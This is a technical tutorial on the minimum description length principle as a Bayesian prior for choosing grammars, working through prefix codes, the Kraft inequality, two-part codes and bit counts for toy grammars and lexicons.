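# Minimum description length as a Bayesian prior against complex grammars

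## The problem of choosing a grammar from examples

The minimum description length principle, usually shortened to MDL, is a rule for choosing among rival explanations of the same data. It favours the explanation that lets someone write down the data most briefly, and the explanation itself counts towards the length. Researchers on language learning have applied it to grammars: the data are sentences that a learner has heard, and the rival explanations are the grammars that could have produced them. The learner should then pick the grammar G for which

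|G| − log p(U|G)

is smallest. The first term is the length of the grammar in bits. The second is the number of bits it takes to write down the observed utterances U with the grammar's help. Bayesian statistics leads to the same choice if the learner starts out with a particular set of beliefs, in which a grammar is less credible the longer it takes to write down.

### Grammars that give probabilities to sentences

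A grammar, in the sense used here, is a finite set of rules that generates sentences. Each rule replaces a placeholder symbol (by convention a capital letter) with a string of other symbols, and a sentence is finished when no placeholders remain. Here is a grammar for a toy language whose only letters are a and b:

S → aBa
B → Bb, or b

Every sentence starts from S, which can only become aBa. The B can then become b, which gives the sentence aba, or Bb, which gives aBba. Replacing the B in aBba with b gives abba. Since B can become Bb any number of times, two lines of rules generate infinitely many sentences, each made up of one or more b's between two a's.

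A stochastic grammar also attaches a probability to each alternative. Suppose B becomes Bb with probability 1/2 and b with probability 1/2. The probability of a sentence is then the product of the probabilities of the choices that lead to it. One choice at B produces aba, so aba has probability 1/2. Two choices produce abba, which has probability 1/4, and every further b halves the figure again. The series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1, as the probabilities of all possible sentences should. (Where a grammar can produce the same sentence in several ways, their probabilities add.)

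The simplest way to calculate the probability of a whole sample is to treat the utterances as independent and multiply their probabilities, as de Marcken (1996) does for convenience in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*. Utterances in real conversation are not independent, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic. If a learner has heard aba, abba and abbba, the toy grammar assigns that sample a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64.

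The probabilities on the rules need some care. Giving every alternative an equal share works for the toy grammar, but Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, works through a case where it fails, a grammar for arithmetic expressions:

S → T, or S + T
T → P, or T × P
P → a, or (S)

If every alternative has probability 1/2, an S produces two T's on average, each T produces two P's on average, and half of the P's open a bracket with a new S inside. Each S therefore produces two new S's on average, and the process has a positive probability of never ending, so the probabilities of the finished sentences add up to less than 1. Lowering the probability of the bracket rule below 1/4 makes them add up to 1. A learner usually has to estimate these rule probabilities from the sample along with the rules themselves.

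Many researchers have objected to putting probabilities into a grammar at all. De Marcken illustrates their objection with the sentence *please remove this egret from my esophagus*, which is rare in English, but not because of the rules of English. He accepts the point but defends probabilities as an aid to learning. English speakers say *a dog* and hardly ever *a dogs*. A stochastic grammar that captures this agreement gives less probability to phrases that nobody says and more to those that people do say, so a learner can recognise it as the better grammar without a teacher and without knowing what anything means. The drawback is that some patterns in speech come from the world and not from the language. A child often hears *eat your peas* and never *eat your plate*, so a learner looking for regularities may wrongly store *eatyourpeas* as a single word.

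### Many grammars fit any finite sample

Horning opens with eight strings: b, bb, aa, aba, baba, abba, bbaba and aabb. From these the computer scientist Jerome Feldman had inferred a grammar that generates all eight and infinitely many others. All eight happen to contain an even number of a's (zero counts as even), and Feldman's grammar captures that pattern. His guess is reasonable, but a ninth string could refute it. Horning points out that other grammars also generate the sample, and at least one of them is shorter than Feldman's.

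The same goes for aba, abba and abbba. The toy grammar generates them, but so does this one, which produces every possible string of a's and b's:

S → SS, or a, or b

And so does a grammar that merely lists what the learner has heard:

S → aba, or abba, or abbba

Horning calls the first kind "universal" and the second "ad hoc". Both exist for any finite sample, as do infinitely many other grammars, since adding any unheard sentence to the list gives another grammar consistent with the evidence. A learner who hears only correct sentences never gets a correction that would show that a grammar is too permissive.

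Probabilities give a reason to prefer the toy grammar to the universal grammar. De Marcken assigns the universal grammar's three alternatives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The string aba then has probability 1/128, compared with 1/2 under the toy grammar. The universal grammar spreads its probability over every string of a's and b's, which leaves little for the strings that occur in the data.

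Probabilities make it even harder to reject the list. If the list gives each of its three sentences probability 1/3, the whole sample has probability 1/27, which is higher than the toy grammar's 1/64. This problem is general. Chen notes in *Bayesian Grammar Induction for Language Modeling* that a learner that only maximizes the probability of the training sentences will end up with a grammar that generates those sentences and nothing else. Such a grammar overfits the sample and gives any new sentence, such as abbbba, probability zero. According to Chen, builders of language models had mostly avoided the problem by limiting the size and form of the grammars they considered, which excluded the list. That works, but it leaves the engineer, rather than the learning rule, to decide which grammars are too big.

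### Bayes' rule for grammars

What the learner lacks is a way to count something other than fit. Bayes' rule provides a place for it:

p(G|U) = p(U|G) × p(G) / p(U)

The prior, p(G), is the probability that the learner assigns to grammar G before hearing any utterances. The likelihood, p(U|G), is the probability that G assigns to the observed utterances; the figures 1/64 and 1/27 above are likelihoods. The posterior, p(G|U), on the left side of the equation, is the probability that the learner should assign to G after hearing U. Finally, p(U) is the overall probability of the utterances, averaged over all grammars and weighted by their priors. It is the same for every grammar, so it doesn't affect their ranking, and a learner who only wants the best grammar can ignore it.

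The grammar with the highest posterior probability is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) grammar. It maximizes p(U|G) × p(G).

Take a learner who considers only the toy grammar and the list. If both start with prior 1/2, the likelihoods decide, and the list comes out with a posterior of about 70%. If the learner starts out nine to one in favour of the toy grammar, the toy grammar ends with about 79% and is the MAP grammar. The break-even point is a prior 64/27, or roughly 2.4, times as large as the list's. With so small a sample, then, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and Bayes' rule is silent on what the prior ought to be. (It does require the learner to fix the prior before the evidence comes in. That already tells somewhat against the list, because beforehand nothing singled it out from the countless other lists of three sentences.)

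Bayes' rule also does not provide a way to find the MAP grammar. There are infinitely many grammars, so no learner can score them all. *Inducing Probabilistic Grammars* (Stolcke and Omohundro, 1994) describes one practical procedure. The program begins with ad hoc rules that cover the sample, then merges symbols step by step to get a more compact grammar that also generates new sentences. It uses the posterior probability to choose which symbols to merge and when to stop.

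### Counting in bits

A sample of a thousand sentences has an extremely small probability under any grammar, and products of such small numbers are awkward to handle, so it is easier to work with logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to give that number, so log 8 = 3 because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero (log 1/8 = −3), and reversing its sign gives a non-negative quantity, measured in bits. A probability of 1/8 corresponds to 3 bits, 1/4 to 2 bits and 1/2 to 1 bit.

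One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such questions can pick out one of eight equally likely possibilities, so a possibility with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Less probable possibilities take more bits.

Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding bits. Under the toy grammar, aba takes 1 bit, abba 2 and abbba 3, so the sample takes 6 bits, which matches its likelihood of 2 to the power −6, or 1/64. The number of bits can be fractional, and the list's likelihood of 1/27 comes to about 4.75 bits. The total for the whole sample is −log p(U|G), which is small when the grammar fits well. This total is also almost exactly the length of the shortest message that could convey the utterances to someone who already has the grammar, so a criterion about probabilities can also serve as one about description length.

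### Where the criterion came from

The idea of measuring a grammar's simplicity by its length predates the mathematics of minimum description length. In *The Logical Structure of Linguistic Theory*, written in 1955, Noam Chomsky proposed choosing the simplest grammar of the proper form. In a passage that de Marcken quotes, Chomsky found it tempting to look for a notation that "converts considerations of simplicity into considerations of length".

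Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who had studied Chomsky's work on grammar, developed a general theory of inference. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned prior probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) print them, with shorter inputs giving a higher prior. Part II, also from 1964, applied the theory to three problems, the third being to find the best grammar for a given set of strings. As Horning describes the method, Solomonoff looked for the grammar that gave the highest total probability to a string made up of the grammar followed by the derivations of the observed sentences. The method thus already included both parts of the later minimum description length criterion, the grammar and the data encoded with it. In *Abstracts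 of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff rates this application the least exact of the three and its results as plausible but subject to the uncertainties of the approximation. Horning made the more serious objection that Solomonoff never asked how likely the measure was to favour a correct grammar, or whether its choices would settle down as evidence accumulated.

Wallace and Boulton (1968) developed a similar idea in *An information measure for classification*. They wanted an objective way to compare different sortings of the same objects into classes, such as fur seals into species. They proposed that the best classification is the one that allows the shortest record of all the measurements, where the record must include a description of the classes. They observed that without this description, more classes always look better, much as a longer list of sentences always fits better. They also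 noted that, in Bayesian terms, the length of the class description acts as minus the logarithm of a prior probability, so the hypothesis with the shortest total message has the highest posterior probability.

Jorma Rissanen, a Finnish information theorist, proposed the minimum description length principle in 1978. He used statistical models rather than programs for a universal machine, so the description lengths could be calculated. Computational linguists adopted the principle in the 1990s. In 1995, Chen searched for grammars using a prior of 2^(−L), where L is the grammar's length in bits, and credited the idea to Solomonoff.

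De Marcken's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed a year later. It is mainly about how a learner could discover the words of a language from text without spaces or from continuous speech, and it gives the criterion for grammars in the form |G| − log p(U|G). De Marcken did not try to derive the criterion from first principles and called it "merely a heuristic", but pointed out that with the prior p(G) = 2^-|G| it selects exactly the MAP grammar. MDL therefore amounts to a Bayesian prior against grammars of high syntactic complexity. Syntactic complexity here is the complexity of the written rules, not of the language they generate. The toy grammar is simple by this measure although it generates infinitely many sentences, while a list of a thousand unrelated sentences is complex although its language is finite.

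## How code lengths correspond to probabilities

The base-2 logarithm converts any probability into a number of bits, but this alone does not show that a message of that length can be written. Coding theory fills this gap by showing that every set of probabilities yields a code, which lets MDL express a grammar's fit to the utterances as a length. It also shows that every code implies a set of probabilities, so MDL can treat the length of a grammar as a prior.

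### Codes that need no separators

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword, to each thing that someone may want to describe. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares two codes for the symbols a, b and c:

a = 0, b = 10, c = 11
a = 0, b = 10, c = 01

In both codes, each codeword stands for exactly one symbol, but codewords run together can still be ambiguous. If c = 01, the message 010 could mean ab (0 then 10) or ca (01 then 0). If c = 11, it can only mean ab, because no other codeword begins with 0. A reader who sees the opening 0 can write down a and start again at the next bit.

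In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so there is no ambiguity about where each codeword ends. A comma after every codeword would also remove the ambiguity, but it would add a third symbol alongside 0 and 1 and lengthen the message.

Some codes that are not prefix codes can also be decoded without ambiguity. Roos (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, gives the example 0, 01, 011, 0111. Every codeword starts with its only 0, so each 0 marks a new codeword, though the reader has to look ahead to see where the previous one ended. MDL can ignore such codes because, as Brockway McMillan proved in 1956, every unambiguously decodable code has the same codeword lengths as some prefix code. Writing Roos's codewords backwards, for example, gives the prefix code 0, 10, 110, 1110.

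### The Kraft inequality

Short codewords are scarce. Once 0 is a codeword, every longer string that begins with 0 is off limits, and that is half of them. Kraft (1949), in *A device for quantizing, grouping, and coding amplitude-modulated pulses*, a master's thesis at MIT, gave the exact limit. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, then in any prefix code

the sum of 2^-L(x) over all x is at most 1.

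Roos proves this by imagining a fair coin flipped repeatedly, with 0 written for heads and 1 for tails, until the bits spell out a codeword. A codeword of length L comes up with probability 2^-L, so in the code 0, 10, 11 the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Only one codeword can come up, because the flipping stops at the first one. The probabilities therefore add up to the probability that some codeword comes up, which cannot exceed 1.

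The proof relies on the prefix property at one point. In the code 0, 10, 01, the flips stop at 0 before they can produce 01, so 01 has probability 0 instead of 1/4. This can't happen in a prefix code, because no codeword begins with another codeword.

The inequality constrains only the lengths of the codewords, so a code can satisfy it without being a prefix code. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 01 have lengths 1, 2 and 2, which satisfy the inequality, but 0 is a prefix of 01. Some prefix code always exists for lengths that satisfy the inequality (here 0, 10 and 11). If the lengths violate it, no code with those lengths is uniquely decodable. The codewords 0, 1, 10 and 11, for instance, give a sum of 1.5, and the string 10 could be read as one codeword or two.

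One can think of the 1 as a budget. A one-bit codeword uses half of it and a ten-bit codeword about a thousandth. At most 2^k things can have codewords of k bits or fewer, since each takes at least 2^-k of the budget. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a description length as any way of scoring prediction rules that satisfies the inequality.

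### From probabilities to codewords

It follows from the coin flips that every prefix code has a matching set of probabilities, 2^-L(x), which is one direction of the correspondence. *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression* (2017) describes how to sample from these probabilities by feeding random bits to the decoder until it produces an output.

Conversely, for any probability distribution P over a finite or countably infinite set, there is a prefix code in which the length L(x) of each codeword is −log P(x), rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up makes L(x) at least −log P(x), so 2^-L(x) is at most P(x). Since the probabilities P(x) add up to 1, the values 2^-L(x) add up to at most 1, which is enough for a prefix code with these lengths to exist.

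It remains to find the codewords. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, marks off intervals on the line from 0 to 1, and so do lecture notes on data compression from the University of Helsinki. Here is the method for four outcomes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

| P(x) | −log P(x) | Length | Interval | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.32 | 2 | 0 to 1/4 | 00 |
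| 0.3 | 1.74 | 2 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 01 |
| 0.2 | 2.32 | 3 | 1/2 to 5/8 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 4 | 5/8 to 11/16 | 1010 |

Each outcome gets an interval of width 2^-L that begins where the previous one ended. Its codeword is the starting point of the interval, written in binary to L places. The last interval starts at 5/8, which is 0.1010 in binary, so its codeword is 1010. This interval contains exactly the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with 1010, and the other intervals match their codewords in the same way. If one codeword were the beginning of another, the longer one's interval would lie inside the shorter one's. The intervals don't overlap, so this is a prefix code.

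The shortest codewords have to be assigned first. In Roos's example, the lengths 3, 2, 3 and 1 satisfy the Kraft inequality with equality, but assigning 000, 01 and 100 to the first three leaves no one-bit codeword for the last.

The method also works for the infinitely many sentences of the toy grammar, which have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The codewords are 0 for aba, 10 for abba, 110 for abbba and so on. Each 1 records a choice of Bb, and the final 0 records the choice of b that ends the sentence. The sample aba, abba, abbba becomes 010110, which is six bits long, as expected from the logarithm of its likelihood.

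### Leftover budget and fractions of a bit

The four codewords in the table use only 11/16 of the budget, so the probabilities 2^-L calculated from their lengths also add up to 11/16. Grünwald calls this a defective distribution and suggests imagining that the missing probability belongs to an extra outcome that never appears. In terms of the coin, the missing 5/16 is the chance that the flips begin with 11 or 1011 and never spell a codeword. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, accept defective distributions in MDL but rule out anything that adds up to more than 1, which no code could match.

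Leftover budget means that some codewords are longer than they have to be. The University of Helsinki notes describe a way to use it up by shortening the longest codeword length by one bit and repeating until the sum is exactly 1. The code is then complete, meaning that no codeword can become shorter unless another becomes longer. There is usually more than one complete code. For the four outcomes above, the complete code 0, 10, 110, 111 averages 1.9 bits per outcome, while the code in the table averages 2.4.

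The waste in the table comes from rounding up, and it can be considerable for single symbols. Roos calculates that code lengths for the letters and spaces of *Alice in Wonderland* average 4.03 bits per character when left at −log P(x) and 4.60 when rounded up. Over a thousand characters that is a loss of 570 bits, easily enough to change the outcome of a comparison between two grammars.

We can avoid this by assigning codewords to whole samples instead of single symbols. The rounding then happens once and adds less than one bit, however long the sample is. For example, the grammar that lists three sentences gives each a probability of 1/3. Encoding the sentences one by one takes 2 bits each, or 6 bits for a sample of three. But there are 27 possible samples of three sentences, so 5 bits are enough to number them all, compared with 4.75 before rounding. As samples grow, the rounding error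 per sentence approaches zero.

Grünwald therefore drops the requirement that lengths be whole numbers. Any non-negative function L counts as a code length function if the sum of 2^-L(x) is at most 1. MDL doesn't require transmitting anything, so only the codewords' lengths matter. With fractional lengths allowed, the correspondence becomes exact, with L(x) = −log P(x) and P(x) = 2^-L(x).

### A code for whole numbers

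Descriptions often include whole numbers with no upper limit, such as the number of rules in a grammar. Ordinary binary notation does not work for these numbers because it is not a prefix code, since 1 is the beginning of 10. Padding every number to the same length works only if the numbers have a maximum known beforehand.

Grünwald's solution is to announce the length first. In the slightly tighter version that Bédard gives, one writes the number in binary and puts a 0 in front for every digit after the first:

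| Number | Binary | Codeword |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 010 |
| 3 | 11 | 011 |
| 6 | 110 | 00110 |
| 1000 | 1111101000 | 0000000001111101000 |

The reader counts the 0s before the first 1 to find how many digits to read after it. A number k takes 2⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1 bits, so 1000 takes 19 bits.

With fractional lengths the formula is simply 2 log k + 1, and Grünwald checks that it satisfies the Kraft inequality. Since 2^-(2 log k + 1) is 1/(2k²), the sum is

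1/2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

Replacing 1/4 with 1/(1 × 2), 1/9 with 1/(2 × 3), 1/16 with 1/(3 × 4) and so on makes every term after the first larger. The replacements equal 1 − 1/2, 1/2 − 1/3, 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, so when they are added, everything but the initial 1 cancels. The whole expression is therefore less than 1/2 × (1 + 1), which is 1.

Using this code amounts to adopting a probability distribution over the whole numbers. It gives the number 1 a probability of 1/2, the number 10 a probability of 1/200, and the number 1000 a probability of 1/2,000,000. The probability is inversely proportional to the square of the number, so it falls fairly slowly as numbers get larger.

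The code takes about twice as many bits as it would if the reader already knew roughly how large the number was. Ten bits are enough for any number up to 1,024. Bédard avoids much of the extra length by applying the same trick again to the part of the code that gives the number's length, which brings 1,000 down to 16 bits. The lengths that a description method assigns, and therefore the probabilities they imply, depend on design decisions like this one.

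### The shortest code on average

The best code for a set of outcomes depends on how often each occurs. Bédard imagines reporting the winners of many races between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the remaining four, 1/64 each. Numbering the horses takes 3 bits per race. The code with lengths −log P(x) uses 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits for the first four horses and 6 bits for each of the others, and averages 2 bits per race. If the horses were evenly matched, the same code would average 4.25 bits, and numbering them would be better.

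The information inequality generalises this. If the outcomes come from a distribution P, then for any other distribution Q

the average of −log Q(x) is greater than the average of −log P(x),

where both averages weight each outcome by its probability under P. The code that matches the source is thus the shortest on average, and it is the only one that achieves the minimum.

The proof uses the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive number t, with equality only when t = 1. Let t = Q(x)/P(x), multiply both sides by P(x), and sum over all x that can occur. The right side becomes the sum of Q(x) minus the sum of P(x), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) is therefore at most zero, so ln Q(x) is on average no greater than ln P(x). Reversing the signs and converting to base 2 gives the inequality, and the two averages are equal only if Q and P agree everywhere.

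The minimum, the average of −log P(x), is the entropy of P. Roos shows that any excess of a real code's average length over the entropy comes from a mismatch between the code's implied probabilities and the true ones, and from leftover budget. For four outcomes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.85 bits and the rounded-up code averages 2.4. Leftover budget accounts for 0.54 of the 0.55-bit difference, so the mismatch is negligible.

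A code with a lower average length can still produce a longer message on a particular sample, but this becomes very unlikely as the sample grows. Grünwald describes two people who encode the same data without knowing what distribution it came from. Each picks a distribution and uses the matching code. If one code has a lower average length under the true distribution, its user is practically certain to get the shorter message on a long enough sample, and the gap grows in proportion to the amount of data. A learner who doesn't know the true distribution can therefore compare hypotheses by their code lengths on a long sample, because the hypothesis whose probabilities are closer to those of the source will eventually encode the data in fewer bits.

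All this assumes that the data came from P, but someone can use the code without believing that they did. A clerk who gives each of the eight horses a three-bit number is using the code that matches equal probabilities, but needn't believe that the horses are equally fast. Grünwald stresses that the distributions in the correspondence are only mathematical objects. Someone who encodes data may have no idea what produced them, and the data may not have come from any distribution. If the implied probabilities are far from the actual frequencies, the message will be longer, but there is no inconsistency. The correspondence therefore doesn't determine whether 2^-L(x) stands for a frequency, a degree of belief or neither.

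### Most strings cannot be compressed

Short codewords are scarce, which limits how many strings any code can shorten. There are 2^n strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by more than k bits, a code has to give it a description of at most n − k − 1 bits. There are 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2^(n−k−1) such descriptions, which is less than 2^(n−k). So fewer than one string in 2^k can be shortened by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is less than one in a million.

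The count applies regardless of how the code works, so it also covers a general-purpose programming language in which the description of a string is a program that prints it.

Grünwald illustrates the point with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The third looks irregular but has about four times as many 0s as 1s. A code that matches a coin with a 1/5 chance of landing on 1 takes about 0.72 bits per symbol for this sequence, or roughly 7,200 bits. The same code would need about 19,200 bits for a sequence with the proportions reversed. A code can shorten some sequences only by lengthening others, and it can considerably shorten only a very small subset of all the sequences that could have occurred.

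This holds only if the code was fixed before anyone saw the data. Afterwards, anyone can design a code that gives the observed sequence the one-bit codeword 1. But the receiver would need that code to read the message, and sending it would take about as many bits as the short codeword saved. A learner who chooses a grammar after hearing the utterances is also choosing a code after seeing the data, so MDL counts the bits of the grammar too.

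## Adding the length of the grammar to the length of the data

A sender who chooses a grammar after seeing the utterances has to tell the receiver which one it is, but this need not take many bits. Grünwald gives an example with nine biased coins, whose chances of landing on 1 are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Each coin has a matching code for sequences of 0s and 1s. The sender finds the coin whose code gives the shortest message, names that coin in log 9 bits (about 3.2), however long the sequence is, and then sends the sequence in that code.

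No single code can avoid this overhead on every message. For example, the toy grammar can be compared with a list that gives aba, abba, abbba and abbbba a probability of 1/4 each. A code that matched the better of the two on every sentence would need a 1-bit codeword for aba and 2-bit codewords for the other three. The Kraft sum for those four codewords is already 1.25, which exceeds the limit of 1.

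### The criterion

Information theorists call a message of this kind a two-part code. It first states a hypothesis and then encodes the data with the hypothesis's help. For grammars, de Marcken writes its length as

|G| + |U|_G

Here |U|_G is the number of bits that describe the utterances to a receiver who already has the grammar.

The code that matches the grammar's own probabilities describes them in −log p(U|G) bits, rounding aside. Substituting this for |U|_G gives

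|G| − log p(U|G)

Grünwald argues that the only reasonable way to encode data under a grammar G is with the code that matches G. This code is the shortest on average if the utterances come from G, and a mismatched code could mislead the learner permanently. If the learner instead used the code that matches another grammar, H, sentences produced by H would have short encodings under the label G, and the learner could keep choosing G however many of them it heard.

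Grünwald finds no equally natural code for the grammars themselves. Any prefix code works in principle, but different codes favour different grammars, which is a standing objection to MDL.

Both lengths are measured in bits of the same message, so they can be added without a weighting factor. A rule is worth adding to the grammar if it shortens the description of the utterances by more bits than it takes to write down. Katzir (2014), in *A cognitively plausible model for grammar induction*, interprets the sum as the memory a learner needs to store a grammar together with the input as the grammar encodes it. On this interpretation, a child needs no mechanism specific to learning, because any theory of what adults know must already specify how they store grammars and use them to analyse sentences, and this determines both lengths.

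### Three grammars for four sentences

Suppose that the learner has heard aba, abba, abbba and abbbba. To measure the grammars we need a code for writing them down, and a crude one is enough. It has seven symbols, each with a 3-bit codeword:

S = 000, B = 001, a = 010, b = 011
bar between alternatives = 100, end of rule = 101, end of grammar = 110

The first symbol of each rule is its left side, so the code needs no arrow. The alternatives of a rule are always equally likely, so the code includes no probabilities. The receiver also knows that four sentences will come after the grammar.

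The toy grammar, S → aBa and B → Bb | b, takes five symbols for the first rule, six for the second and one to mark the end of the grammar. That makes 12 symbols, or 36 bits:

000 010 001 010 101 001 001 011 100 011 101 110

The four sentences have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 and take 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits:

0 10 110 1110

The complete message is therefore 46 bits long.

The universal grammar, S → SS | a | b, has only nine symbols and takes 27 bits, but its data part is much longer. Each S becomes SS, a or b with probability 1/3. Producing aba takes five choices, two of SS and three of a letter, so each derivation has probability 1/243. The string has two derivations, because the first SS can split it into a and ba or into ab and a. Its probability is 2/243, or 6.9 bits. The longer sentences have 5, 14 and 42 derivations and take 8.8, 10.5 and 12.0 bits. Together the four sentences take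 38.2 bits, and the complete message takes 65.2 bits.

(Adding up the derivations matters here. A sender who spelled out one derivation of each sentence, choice by choice, would make 32 three-way choices and use 50.7 bits. The extra 12.5 bits would tell the receiver how each string was split, which the learner never observed.)

The list, S → aba | abba | abbba | abbbba, has 24 symbols and takes 72 bits. Picking one of four sentences takes 2 bits, so the data part is 8 bits long and the total is 80.

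| Grammar | Symbols | Bits for grammar | Bits for data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy grammar | 12 | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| Universal grammar | 9 | 27 | 38.2 | 65.2 |
| List | 24 | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The toy grammar has the shortest total, although it comes second in both columns. A sender who used no grammar and spelled out the sentences in the same 3-bit code, with a marker after each one, would need 22 symbols, or 66 bits. The universal grammar saves less than one bit on this because it captures almost nothing about the sentences. The list is longer than the plain text because it spells out all four sentences and then uses another 8 bits to give the order in which the learner heard them.

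The toy grammar has a closer rival:

S → Ba
B → Bb | a

This grammar generates the same sentences as the toy grammar, plus aa. It is one symbol shorter, which saves 3 bits. But it assigns half its probability to aa, which the learner never heard, so each observed sentence takes one more bit to encode than under the toy grammar. Its total is 33 + 14 = 47 bits, one more than the toy grammar's. With only the first three sentences, the two grammars would tie at 42 bits. MDL rejects the list and the universal grammar by wide margins, but after four sentences it favors excluding aa from the language by only one bit.

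### What each term does alone

A learner who ignored |G| and looked only at the data column would choose the list. No grammar that treats utterances as independent can encode these four sentences in fewer than 8 bits, because by the information inequality, the encoding is shortest when each sentence's probability equals its frequency in the sample. Here each frequency is 1/4, which is the probability the list assigns to each sentence.

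A learner who looked only at |G| would choose the universal grammar. This is close to the way in which Noam Chomsky first proposed to compare grammars. Chomsky (2021), in *Simplicity and the form of grammars*, looks back on a student thesis about Hebrew, written between 1949 and 1951, in which the starting point was to rank grammars by the number of symbols they contain. A plain count proved too crude. Chomsky illustrates this with two pairs of rules:

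X → YWB and X → YW
X → BWY and X → YW

Both pairs have seven symbols, although the first expresses a common pattern, in which B is optional at the end, and the second expresses no pattern that linguists would expect to find in a language. If parentheses mark optional elements, the first pair shrinks to X → YW(B), with four symbols, while the second stays at seven. Length thus measures simplicity only after the linguist has chosen a notation, and Chomsky treats each notational device as an empirical hypothesis about human language. Even with a fixed notation, finding the shortest grammar by hand was infeasible, so the thesis instead uses an ordering of the rules that no swap of two neighbouring rules could improve.

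A learner who counts only the length of the grammar can choose the wrong one, even with better notation. Rasin, Berger and colleagues (2021) give an example from French in *Approaching explanatory adequacy in phonology using Minimum Description Length*. Speakers may drop an l or r at the end of a word if it follows a consonant such as b or t, so *table* can sound like "tab" and *quatre* like "kat". The r of *gare* ("station") must stay because it follows a vowel. A child who has stored both versions of many such words can shorten the grammar by storing only the long versions and adding a rule that makes l and r optional. The correct rule is longer because it must also state where the sounds may be dropped. The shorter rule still generates everything the child has heard, so a child who prefers the shortest grammar will adopt it and accept "ga" for *gare*. The child never discovers the mistake,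 because nothing people say shows that "ga" is impossible.

Rasin and colleagues point out that the child would go even further, because a still shorter grammar has an empty vocabulary and rules that can insert any sound anywhere. This grammar is the counterpart of S → SS | a | b.

Some linguists responded by reversing the preference. Under the subset principle, a learner rejects a grammar if another one fits the data and generates only part of the first one's language. This excludes "ga", but it causes the opposite error. A child who has heard *sable* ("sand") only with its l will conclude that the l is obligatory, even if many similar words can drop theirs. Rasin and colleagues argue that MDL avoids both errors by weighing economy against restrictiveness. The condition on the French rule adds a fixed number of bits to the grammar. Without the condition, the grammar assigns probability to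 forms such as "ga", so the words that French speakers use take more bits each time they occur.

### Words as part of the grammar

The same calculation applies to learning words. De Marcken considers a learner who receives the string *themanonthemoon* without spaces. A grammar here is simply a lexicon. Every lexicon contains the single letters at no cost, and any longer word has to be spelled out with the letters' codewords. De Marcken compares three lexicons, each with its own prefix code:

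| Lexicon | Bits for grammar | Bits for data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Letters and *the* | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Letters and *themanonthemoon* | 44 | 4 | 48 |

Spelling out *the* in the lexicon takes 12 bits, but the message can then use a 3-bit codeword for it twice, and the data part becomes 14 bits shorter. Storing the whole string as one word reduces the data part to a single 4-bit codeword, but only by moving the 44 bits of spelling into the lexicon.

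The best of these three lexicons is also the one a linguist would choose, but this is partly because of which three were selected. The letters *them* also occur twice in the string, once in *the man* and once in *the moon*. If *o* and *n* get 2-bit codewords, *them* and *a* get 3-bit codewords, and the remaining letters get 4-bit codewords, the lexicon takes 16 bits and the data 21, for a total of 37, three fewer than with *the*. With so short a sample, MDL cannot distinguish a word from an accidental repetition. A longer text would contain *the* before many other letters, and the advantage of *them* would disappear.

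De Marcken also leaves some information out of the count on purpose. The receiver would need to know which codeword belongs to which word, and where each word in the lexicon ends. A full count would include the bits needed to encode this information, and they could easily outweigh a two-bit advantage.

### What rule probabilities cost

So far the alternatives of a rule have been equally likely. A learner who estimates their probabilities has to include them in |G|. A rule with m alternatives adds m − 1 numbers, since the probabilities sum to 1. These numbers are the parameters of the grammar.

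An arbitrary probability has infinitely many digits, so the sender has to round it. One option is to send counts. If the learner has seen a two-way rule used n times, the best-fitting probability is one of the fractions 0/n, 1/n, ..., n/n. Naming one of these n + 1 values takes log(n + 1) bits, or 13.3 bits for n = 10,000.

Grünwald shows that this is more precise than necessary. Suppose that the two alternatives are about equally frequent in 10,000 uses. The sender can choose probabilities from a coarser grid, and the loss from rounding is largest when the observed frequency lies halfway between two grid points:

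| Distance between grid points | Bits to name a point | Largest loss from rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | about 72 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.7 bits |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | less than 0.001 bits |

A spacing of 0.01, which is 1/√n, is clearly the best of the three. In general, naming a point on a grid with spacing d takes log(1/d) bits, while the loss from rounding is proportional to nd². The sum of the two is smallest when d is proportional to 1/√n. Naming the point then takes about log √n, or (1/2) log n bits. For k parameters the cost is about

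(k/2) log n

plus an amount that does not depend on n. Statisticians know this expression as the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978.

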